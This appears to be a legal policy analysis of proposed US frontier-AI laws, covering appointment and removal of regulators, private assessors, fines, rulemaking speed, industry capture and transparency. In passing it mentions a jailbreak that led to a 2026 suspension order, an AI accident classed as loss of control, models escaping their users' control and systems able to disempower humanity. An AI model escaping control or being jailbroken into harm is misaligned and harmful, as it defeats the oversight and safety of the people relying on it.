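A developer can defeat an order without disputing that its model is dangerous, by arguing that the official who signed it did not validly hold the post or that Congress had not given that official the power to sign it. Careful drafting can prevent most of these challenges. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out one popular design, a commission whose members the president cannot freely dismiss.

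### Who may appoint the officials

The Constitution's Appointments Clause distinguishes principal officers from inferior officers. The president nominates principal officers, such as Cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers go through the same process unless Congress lets the president, a court or the head of a department appoint them alone. The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules under the Act. That appointment would be constitutional only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

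Whether an officer is principal or inferior depends more on supervision than on title. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to a Coast Guard appeals court were inferior officers because Senate-confirmed officials directed and supervised their work. One official could remove them from the court without giving a reason, and a higher court within the executive branch could reverse their decisions.

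*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned the judges who decide whether patents are valid. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed them, and no Senate-confirmed official could reverse their decisions. Five justices held that inferior officers could not have that much power. The Court left the judges in place but allowed the Senate-confirmed director of the patent office to review their decisions.

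The Secretary could probably dismiss the Under Secretary at will, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove. But the bill does not specify whether the Secretary could change the Under Secretary's rules or licensing decisions. The U.S. House text expressly gives the Secretary final authority over emergency orders, so a developer could argue that Congress deliberately withheld that authority over the rules.

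The government would probably win that argument because of *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). The case concerned a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services health insurers must cover. The Court held that the members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. Congress could remove the remaining doubt with one sentence allowing the Secretary of Commerce to review anything the Under Secretary does.

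A second, smaller problem is that the Constitution requires Congress to establish offices "by Law", and the bill mentions this one only in its definitions. In July 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a criminal case against Donald Trump because she found that no statute authorized the appointment of the special prosecutor. Most judges would probably accept the FRONTIER Act's wording because it names the post and specifies who fills it, but an ordinary section creating the office would be safer.

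Trahan's Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would satisfy the Appointments Clause whether the post was principal or inferior. Filling the post before confirmation could be difficult, because the general law on temporary officials applies when someone leaves a post and may not cover one that nobody has held. Congress should therefore specify who does the job until the Senate confirms someone.

A joint committee needs fewer new appointments because its members already hold office. In *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893), the Court allowed Congress to put the Army's chief engineer, without a new appointment, on a commission to create a park in Washington because the work was related to his existing duties. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also join a committee that suspends dangerous models without a new appointment. It would be harder to justify including the head of the government's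 personnel office, who is a vice chair of the White House task force.

An agency that appoints a judge improperly may have to rehear that judge's cases. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the judge in an investment adviser's agency hearing had not been properly appointed, and ordered a new hearing before a different judge. An AI developer that won on this ground could get a suspension set aside while its model was still dangerous.

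### Whether Congress can protect them from dismissal

For most of the past century, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission. It reasoned that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's.

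The Court then narrowed the exception. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), it rejected two layers of protection from removal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss members of an auditing board only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court rejected such protection for a single director who led an agency.

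The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended the exception in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held by six votes to three that he could do so and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". His examples of that power were making binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in court.

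An AI commission that licensed developers or suspended models would do at least one of those things, so the president could dismiss its members at will. At-will removal also limits the independence of a joint committee. If the Secretary of Defense voted to suspend a model the president wanted to keep running, the president could replace the secretary before the next vote.

In a dissent that two other justices joined, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution does not mention a general power to remove officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she also objected that the ruling unsettled a practice dating back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. The practical case for her view is particularly strong for AI, because a president with close ties to one developer could dismiss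 a commissioner for restricting that developer's model. Roberts answered that voters need to know whom to blame, and they cannot know this if officials are free from the president's control.

The majority made an exception for the Federal Reserve that is hard to reconcile with its general rule. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld an order that kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continued, as Ballotpedia explains. The vote was 5–4. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension", according to Talking Points Memo. The exception is based on the history of early American national banks, so a new AI regulator could not use it.

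An investigative board has a better chance of independence than one that can issue orders. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether bodies that only investigate and inform Congress exercise executive power. An AI accident board that published findings but could not issue orders might therefore keep some protection from removal for its members. Giving the board subpoena power would weaken its claim to that protection, because it would be using legal force against private companies.

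*Slaughter* also did not decide how far Congress can protect inferior officers and career staff. An AI body would depend on its testers, who could report that a popular model is dangerous more freely if political appointees could not fire them for it. For now, Congress can still rely on ordinary civil-service protections, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may affect them too.

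Congress can use voting rules to limit the president's influence over a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for votes, or more than a simple majority for decisions. For a five-member AI commission with three members from the president's party, Congress could require four votes for any decision, so at least one member of the other party would have to agree. The president could respond by dismissing both minority members, but the remaining three would not have enough votes to act.

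A commission without enough members could not suspend a dangerous model or approve a safe one. The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed a member. If the chair could issue short-term orders alone, the commission could still act in an emergency.

Congress could also put job protections in a bill and hope that they survive in court. But when the Court has found such a protection invalid, it has usually removed only that clause and left the agency's powers intact. The president would then control a regulator that Congress had meant to be independent. To avoid this, Congress could provide that certain powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

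Congress would find it difficult to take powers back later. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in his separate opinion in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill reducing executive power, so Congress might need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Members deciding whether to let an official suspend AI models should therefore ask whether they would trust a president they dislike with that power.

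Developers gain less from challenging job protections than from challenging appointments. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court held that an official's decisions are not invalid just because the law unconstitutionally protected the official from dismissal. A developer would have to show that the protection caused it harm, for example because the president had wanted to replace the official and could not.

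### Moving powers into a joint body

A president who wants faster decisions could not use an executive order to let the White House task force suspend models in place of the Secretary of Commerce, because Congress gave Commerce its powers by statute. Presidents once had authority to move powers between agencies unless Congress objected. Richard Nixon used it in 1970 to create the Environmental Protection Agency from parts of several departments. That authority expired at the end of 1984.

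The Secretary also cannot give the power to the task force without permission from Congress. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide some questions that Congress had assigned to the commission. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency can normally delegate to its own staff but needs permission from Congress to delegate to outsiders. Commerce could ask the task force for advice, but the Secretary would still have to make the decision.

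Powers that Congress gave directly to the president are more flexible, because a general law lets the president delegate them to agency heads and other Senate-confirmed officials. The law does not mention committees, so the president would do better to delegate to one member of a task force than to the whole group.

Scholars disagree about whether the president can tell a secretary how to use a power that Congress gave the secretary. In 2001 Elena Kagan, then a law professor, argued that courts should usually read such laws as allowing presidential direction. Peter Strauss, another law professor, replied in 2007 that the president oversees these decisions but does not make them. Strauss's view gives more weight to the words Congress chose, and a secretary who must sign an order personally has a reason to check the evidence. But a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses, so in practice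 the dispute mainly affects whose reasons a court examines.

A law creating a joint committee could avoid these problems by giving the power to the committee itself and specifying whether its members keep their existing powers.

### Whether legislators may take part

The Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold federal office while serving in Congress. This limits their ability to take seats on an AI body, which they may want because they do not trust the president to run it alone. Congress cannot avoid this rule by giving executive work to someone it controls.

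In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, decide which spending cuts the president had to make. Apart from impeachment, only Congress could begin the process of removing the Comptroller General. The Court held that such an official could not execute the law.

Even a nonvoting seat on an agency can be unconstitutional. The Federal Election Commission once included two officers of Congress as nonvoting members. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that this violated the Constitution because their mere presence could influence the commission. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress also cannot let one of its chambers overturn an agency's decision by itself.

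Congress can still require reports, hold hearings and use its own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would have the Comptroller General report every year on whether there are enough licensed assessors and how independent they are of the AI industry. This is constitutional because the Comptroller General would not grant or revoke licenses. The reports could also be useful to Congress because the Secretary of Commerce cannot dismiss the Comptroller General.

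### How precisely Congress must write the mandate

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is lenient. The only year in which the Supreme Court struck down laws for giving an agency too much discretion was 1935.

The Supreme Court confirmed the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, schools and low-income people. Congress set no maximum, but required the payments to be "sufficient" for the program. Six justices thought this was enough, because the FCC could collect no more and no less than the program needed. Gorsuch, writing for three dissenters, argued that Congress had handed over its power to tax and should at least have set a rate or a limit. His objection has some force, since the FCC also has considerable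 influence over what the program needs.

An AI law would probably survive a constitutional challenge if it named the harms officials must prevent and the facts they must consider. An instruction simply to make AI "safe" might also survive, since courts have upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest". But such a vague mandate would be more vulnerable if the Court adopted Gorsuch's view, especially if a company's managers could go to prison for breaking rules that officials wrote.

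The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for officials who rely on old laws. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. The EPA had based the plan on a rarely used part of a 1970 law.

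*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) shows how this reasoning can apply to emergency powers. Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court ruled against him 6–3, but the majority disagreed about why. Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three in the majority thought the law's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

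The dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad powers. The government could make the same argument about export controls on AI. But the June order against Anthropic also shut off two models for Americans at home, which makes it look less like foreign policy. The six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority could rule against a similar order without agreeing on the doctrine, by deciding that using a hosted model is not an "export".

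Commerce's withdrawal of its own rule would make such an order harder to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that a Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports, but Commerce rescinded it in May 2025. Judges may doubt that an old law plainly covers advanced AI if the department removed its own controls a year earlier.

Under *Loper Bright*, judges now decide what unclear words mean in new AI laws as well as old ones, but Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term. The FRONTIER Act does this for "substantial modification", the kind of change to a model that requires a new public report, but not for "loss of control". Congress should expressly authorize officials to define any technical term whose meaning is likely to change.

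Judges also have to deal with drafting mistakes. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but that section has only numbered paragraphs. The threshold is in paragraph 12 and L is the twelfth letter, so a judge could see what the drafters meant and would probably correct the mistake. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out that some of the bill's cross-references do not work. These errors are easy to fix before a vote, but if they become law, a developer's lawyers could exploit them.

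### Whether private assessors may hold public power

The FRONTIER Act relies on private companies to judge whether developers control their risks well enough. The Constitution allows the government to use private experts, but it limits those experts' power to bind other people.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners agree on wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected mainly that companies could use the law against their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices but a government commission could reject or change them.

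Litigation over horse racing has tested how much control the government must keep over a private body that writes and enforces rules. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce safety rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power.

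Appeals courts still disagreed about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking process but objected that the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole law, reasoning that the FTC could review penalties and write rules controlling how the authority enforced it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit and one of the other courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, which had also allowed the FCC to use a private company to administer its fund.

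In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers, from expelling Alpine from the industry before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion could have destroyed the company before any government official looked at its case.

Independent verification organizations would have less power than either of these private regulators. They would report weaknesses, recommend repairs and refer urgent cases, while government officials would decide whether to issue an order or sue. The Fifth Circuit might still object to their right to demand records and interview staff, since investigation is usually government work. But if a developer refused, a public official would sue it, and a judge would decide whether it owed a fine.

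The constitutional risk would increase if the Under Secretary made an assessor's recommendations automatically binding, because a private company could then require a developer to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Trahan's revisions are safer because the government would order the repairs. But her plan would also have the government choose the evaluators, which would make them look more like public officials, so Congress should limit them to fact-finding and advice.

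### Whether the body may impose fines itself

An agency can fine a company faster without going to court, but the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, including most in which the government seeks money as punishment. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court applied that right to a hedge fund manager whom the SEC had ordered to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges.

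On June 4, 2026, the Court limited the effect of that decision. The FCC had fined AT&T $57 million for failing to protect customers' location data, and the company argued that it should have had a jury trial first. The Court upheld the FCC's process 8–1. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fine was not binding, because AT&T could have refused to pay. The Justice Department would then have had to sue and prove its case to a jury, which would not have to defer to the FCC's findings.

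An AI body could use the same system. It could investigate, hold an informal hearing and announce a proposed fine. To follow the FCC model closely, Congress should include these protections:

- The company owes no interest or extra penalty if it waits for a trial.
- The agency cannot use an unpaid fine against the company in other decisions.
- The jury decides the facts for itself.

This process is slower than imposing a binding fine. The Justice Department has five years to sue over an FCC fine, and it can decide not to sue. In a cross-agency body, the department could therefore effectively veto punishment, even if every other member wanted it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits instead.

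The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because Homeland Security could impose a binding fine after its own hearing. The government's best precedent is *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking new workplace-safety rules without a jury. In her *Jarkesy* dissent, Sotomayor argued that Congress should remain free to enforce new public duties this way, and warned that more than 200 laws could be at risk.

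A duty to keep a working shutdown system fits her argument well, since it has no close equivalent in older law. A fine for letting a model damage someone's property looks more like an ordinary negligence case, so a developer would have a better claim to a jury. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's procedure. Homeland Security could still order an immediate shutdown, because the right to a jury normally doesn't apply to orders that only tell a company to stop.

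### How the two bills would fare

The FRONTIER Act would probably survive most of these challenges with small changes. The Sanders–Casar bill has a simpler structure but a less certain mandate.

| Issue | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Probably valid; Trahan's version is safer | Valid if the Senate confirms the secretary |
| Dismissal | The Secretary of Commerce can dismiss the Under Secretary, and the president can dismiss the Secretary | The president can dismiss the secretary |
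| Transfer of powers | Only Congress can move them out of Commerce | Congress can move existing AI offices into the department |
| Seats for legislators | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Mandate | Detailed, with some undefined terms | Clear about the ban, less clear about what it covers |
| Private power | Assessors advise and officials decide | The advisory board has no power to decide |
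| Penalties | The government must sue for fines | Prison requires a criminal trial; dissolving a company should require a court |

The FRONTIER Act would not protect the Secretary or Under Secretary from dismissal, so *Slaughter* would not invalidate any part of it. The bill defines catastrophic risk specifically. Its registration fees must be "sufficient to offset" the cost of running the register, which is easier to measure than the needs of the telephone program in *Consumers' Research*.

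A president might object to the clause that makes the bill's emergency procedure the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. During a war, the president could claim a constitutional power to bypass the procedure. *Youngstown* suggests that this argument would usually fail against a private company in the United States, especially since Congress would have expressly forbidden other methods. The clause would not stop the president from pressing the Secretary to use the procedure, or not to restrict a model.

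The bill's fines are consistent with *Jarkesy* because the Attorney General must go to court. But a company sued for violating an emergency order could not reopen the question of whether a final order was valid. A jury could decide whether the company had kept its model running, but not whether the model had been dangerous. A developer might argue that this denies it a full jury trial. The government would answer that the fine punishes disobedience, and that the company had a separate chance to challenge the order before a judge.

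The major questions doctrine would pose little problem for the Sanders–Casar bill, since Congress would have clearly approved a ban on superintelligence. The ban's scope is harder to settle because it includes systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A judge who read "broad range" generously might find that some existing models already qualify. Congress could prevent this by listing the tests that determine whether a system is covered, or by expressly letting the department set them.

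A second definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from other abilities. Such an inference is a reasonable basis for refusing a license but a weak one for a 20-year prison sentence. Congress could reserve prison for people who ignored a written order about a particular system.

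The "corporate death penalty" also needs a clearer procedure. If the department had issued a company's charter to develop AI, it could probably revoke that charter after its own hearing, as other agencies revoke licenses. But American companies normally get their legal existence from a state, and governments have traditionally gone to court to end it. To dissolve a company, the department should therefore have to prove its case to a judge, and to a jury if it also wanted a fine.

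## Rulemaking, transparency and safeguards against misuse

An AI body with sound legal authority could still write its rules too late or use its powers unfairly. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to finish three sets of rules, but agencies rarely write contested rules that fast. The Act's rules would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, govern the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties.

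### How long rulemaking takes

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The wait is 60 days for a major rule, which usually means one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more.

Estimates of how long it takes to write a rule differ widely because researchers count different rules and start the clock at different points. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 significant rules from the start of work to the final text. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The advocacy group Public Citizen started counting when a rule first appeared in the government's published agenda. It found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules, and almost four at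 the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports an average of 4.4 years for economically significant rules when agencies asked for public views before drafting, though agencies may reserve that step for rules that are difficult anyway.

Other estimates are much lower. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 13 months. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes a study by Jason and Susan Yackee that found a median of 12 months from published draft to final rule.

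These findings are compatible because most rules are routine, which makes a median a poor guide to the hard ones. The federal workplace-safety agency, which expects industry to fight almost everything it issues, finished only four rules in the period Cato examined, and they took a decade on average. AI rules would also affect powerful companies, which would probably ask for more time to comment. According to The Regulatory Review, rules with an extended comment period took a median of about 2.1 years, compared with about one year for the rest. But the FRONTIER Act bill already specifies much of the content of its rules, so 12 to 18 months would be a realistic target.

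Routine steps alone would take up most of the 180 days. The executive order on White House review recommends at least 60 days for comments in most cases and gives reviewers up to 90 days to examine a draft. That leaves 30 days to write the proposal, read the comments and revise the text, with no time for a second review. President Trump has also told agencies to plan to revoke ten existing regulations for each new one (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). Commerce might avoid this requirement through its national security exemption.

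If the office missed its deadline, a court could order it to finish but would normally allow more time. Large developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, so they might write them before any federal minimum existed.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not lower them. This makes some sense for the revenue and spending thresholds. Inflation gradually pushes small companies over a fixed dollar amount, and the ban on lowering the thresholds stops an ambitious official from extending the law to firms that Congress meant to leave alone.

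A fixed computing threshold can miss dangerous models as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, which no longer exceeds the threshold. A new company could then train an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer. It would not have to file incident reports, and the Secretary of Commerce could not use the bill's emergency power against it.

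Under the bill's criteria, the Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold. But the review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted, and a judge would probably give more weight to the word "increase" than to the criteria. An official who found a dangerous model below the threshold could only ask Congress for a new law.

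The European Commission has broader powers, because it can change the EU's computing threshold and can designate a particular model below it as a systemic risk. Congress could create a similar designation power and require published test results for each designation. That would cover a dangerous small model without regulating every small company. It would also be quicker than setting a new threshold, which under the bill could not take effect until 180 days after publication of the final rule.

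### Faster ways to set requirements

An agency can issue an interim final rule, which binds companies at once and invites comments afterward. In its 2026 study, GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal for comment, and 116 of those were interim final rules. Agencies asked for comments on 99 percent of the interim rules.

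An agency that issues a rule without first proposing it for public comment usually has to show "good cause", meaning that advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The FRONTIER Act allows this, because the procedure it adopts includes the good-cause exception. However, courts often reject a tight deadline by itself as good cause. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly authorizing interim rules for the first year, as it did for pandemic loans to small businesses in 2020.

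A direct final rule is less useful. The agency publishes it as final but must withdraw it if anyone submits an adverse comment, so a single developer could stop it.

Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its powers, and agencies can issue it without a comment period. They can update it as testing methods change, but they can't use it to impose new duties, and the next official can easily withdraw it. Within a month of an order by Trump in January 2025, the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had removed AI guidance from their websites, according to Kraus.

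An agency can also adopt an outside organization's technical standard by rule. This saves work and draws on engineers' knowledge, but the rule normally adopts one edition, so each update needs another rule. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by requiring developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, which can change without a new rule. But developers' own employees may write those practices.

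| Tool | Time to take effect | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | About a year, often several | Speed |
| Interim final rule | Can be immediate | Comment before companies must comply |
| Direct final rule | Usually months | Any chance of surviving an objection |
| Guidance | Days or weeks | Binding force |
| Outside technical standard | As long as the rule that adopts it | Some public control over the content |

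The body could keep pace with advances in AI reasonably well if it put lasting duties in rules and testing methods in guidance. For example, a rule could require every developer to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, while officials listed the current tests in guidance and updated it every few months. A developer that used a different test would have to show that it was equally effective.

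### Capture by industry

A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, hear from them constantly and may hope to work for them later. AI regulators are especially vulnerable to capture because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who helps lead the White House task force, told Curi that the group would stay in close touch with AI companies. His background gives him knowledge that few officials have, but the public would have more reason to trust the group if it published a list of its contacts with those companies.

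Industry has already changed federal policy on AI. According to the R Street Institute, Trump dropped a planned 90-day review of new models after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies, and the June 2026 order allowed 30 days. The leaders may have been right, but executive orders don't go through notice and comment, so people outside the industry had no formal chance to respond to that argument.

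The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, but it has no similar rule for the Under Secretary or the office's staff. General ethics law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances and bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. Congress could add a ban on working for a frontier developer during that year, but a much longer ban would make specialists harder to recruit.

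Companies can also seek changes during White House review, which is less visible to outsiders. GAO found in 2009 that reviewers had changed 10 of the 12 rules it examined, including the legal text of five. Agencies did not consistently record where the changes came from. GAO had earlier made eight recommendations for a more open process, and the White House had carried out only one. An AI law could require a public record of every change reviewers make and who requested it.

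The SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would also let companies apply for waivers of federal rules that affect their AI activities, as Kraus explains. The White House science office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver, and waivers could last up to ten years with renewals. A developer might use one to avoid the Under Secretary's rules on safety frameworks, but not the duties in the FRONTIER Act itself.

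### Regulators that are also customers

If the Defense Department sat on a joint committee, it might have to vote on suspending a model that its forces used. It might also vote on a company with which it had a contract dispute, as it has had with Anthropic since February 2026. The Commerce Department has a milder conflict of interest because it promotes the exports of companies it would restrict.

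Governments have often dealt with such conflicts by separating the jobs. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed nuclear power. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department broke up an agency that had collected royalties from the same companies whose offshore drilling it inspected.

A cross-agency body can't completely separate its members from their other work, because they are included for the experience it gives them. It could still require each agency to disclose its contracts with a developer before a vote. An agency that buys from the developer, or from a direct competitor, could be allowed to present evidence but not to vote. If most members were customers, Congress would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that barred only agencies with very large contracts from voting.

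### Selective enforcement

Officials can misuse a valid power by applying it to one company and ignoring the same danger at another. The R Street Institute made this complaint about the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because the government had published no criteria and, by R Street's account, the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also warned that a later administration could use the same power against any company it found inconvenient, and that other countries would see a reason to build their own AI rather than rely on American models.

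The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would require the Secretary of Commerce to give written reasons, but not to compare the suspended model with others. Congress could require the department to run the same test on similar models within two weeks and explain any difference in treatment. This comparison should not delay the first order, because finding the same danger in a second model would not justify leaving both running.

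### Decisions that leave no record

An official can also fail by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary of Commerce to reply when an IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would see every emergency order but might never learn of a decision not to issue one.

Shared responsibility makes it harder to hold any one agency accountable. After a disaster, Homeland Security could blame Commerce for withholding an incident report, and Commerce could blame an intelligence agency for withholding a warning. If each had only part of the evidence, both might be right, and nobody would answer for the failure.

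Congress could reduce the problem by naming one official who must answer every referral in writing within a few days. The answer would list the agencies consulted and what each advised. The congressional committees could receive it confidentially, so they would know whom to question later.

### What the public could find out

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVOs' assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from such requests. Since developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular report, the public would mainly lose access to the redacted passages and the evidence behind the report.

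The exemption would also remove an independent check on redactions. A journalist can normally ask a judge to decide whether a redacted passage is a trade secret. Under the U.S. House text, only officials could start a review of a redaction, and the Under Secretary would decide it.

This exemption doesn't cover developers' incident reports, which come under a different section of the bill. Officials could still withhold much of what those reports contain, because the Supreme Court read the general exemption for confidential business information broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). But officials would normally have to release any part that no exemption covered. Congress could treat assessment reports the same way and reserve an absolute exemption for model weights, security details and information that would help someone build a weapon.

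By January 2028, the Under Secretary would also start sending Congress and the president a yearly incident report with only anonymized and aggregated information. An event like OpenAI's July 2026 accident might just be counted in a table as a loss of control, with no explanation of its cause.

The body's structure would also affect how much the public could learn about its work. The Government in the Sunshine Act requires open meetings only at agencies led by several people, most of whom the president appointed to that post with the Senate's approval. The Act would cover a five-member AI commission, but not an agency led by a single secretary or a committee of Cabinet members who sat on it because of their other jobs. In *Symons v. Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Board* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that members who serve on a board because of another office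 don't meet the appointment requirement.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups of outside advisers to have balanced membership and generally open meetings, and would probably cover the FRONTIER Act's expert panels. The advisory committee law exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, such as the White House task force as announced. In *In re Cheney* (2005), a case about an energy task force under Vice President Dick Cheney, the same appeals court held that a group keeps this exemption when outsiders take part, as long as they have no vote or veto.

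The public may also be unable to obtain the task force's own records. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the court held that a presidential task force of senior officials was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. People could still request the copies that member agencies hold.

A joint AI committee would have to close most of its discussions to the public because they would involve secret intelligence or company data. Disclosing its votes, dissents and meetings with companies would therefore make it more accountable than an open-meeting rule would.

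### Watchdogs and expiry dates

Federal departments have inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse and can subpoena documents. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention them, but Commerce's inspector general could already examine whether the Secretary had favored one developer. An inspector general has less reach over other departments, which might hold some of the evidence. Congress solved a similar problem in financial regulation by creating a council of inspectors general that can jointly review the Financial Stability Oversight Council.

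Inspectors general are also easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

GAO is better protected because it belongs to the legislative branch. Adding the use of emergency orders to its yearly report on IVOs would be an easy improvement, since GAO could compare cases in which the Secretary acted with cases in which the Secretary did not. But GAO can only recommend changes, and the executive branch can easily ignore it, as GAO's experience with White House review shows.

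A sunset clause ends a law or office on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Cruz and Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, recently proposed an advisory commission on emerging technology that would end in 2032 so that Congress could reconsider its role, according to News From The States. The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause.

An expiry date makes lawmakers look at how officials have used a power, but it also lets opponents end a useful program by doing nothing. In July 2023, a program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists expired because Congress did not renew it, and federal officials lost their authority to inspect the plants. For AI, it would be safer for only the emergency power to expire, perhaps after five years, and for incident reporting to be permanent. Congress could also guarantee a vote on renewal before the deadline.

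### The government's own use of AI

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". This exclusion is justified because the Secretary of Commerce should not be able to stop a military operation that the president has approved, and private assessors should not review secret war plans.

The exclusion affects much more than emergency orders, because the same definition determines what developers must put in their frameworks and what IVOs must assess. A developer that sells the Defense Department a version of its model with fewer safeguards could argue that its IVO need not consider what might go wrong when the department uses that version. The text supports that reading, but it also supports the reply that a model that escapes its user's control is no longer carrying out the government's activity.

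The bill also doesn't specify who decides whether an activity is lawful. An agency may rely on a classified legal opinion that neither the developer nor the Under Secretary can read. The bill doesn't specify whether a contractor's work counts as the government's, either.

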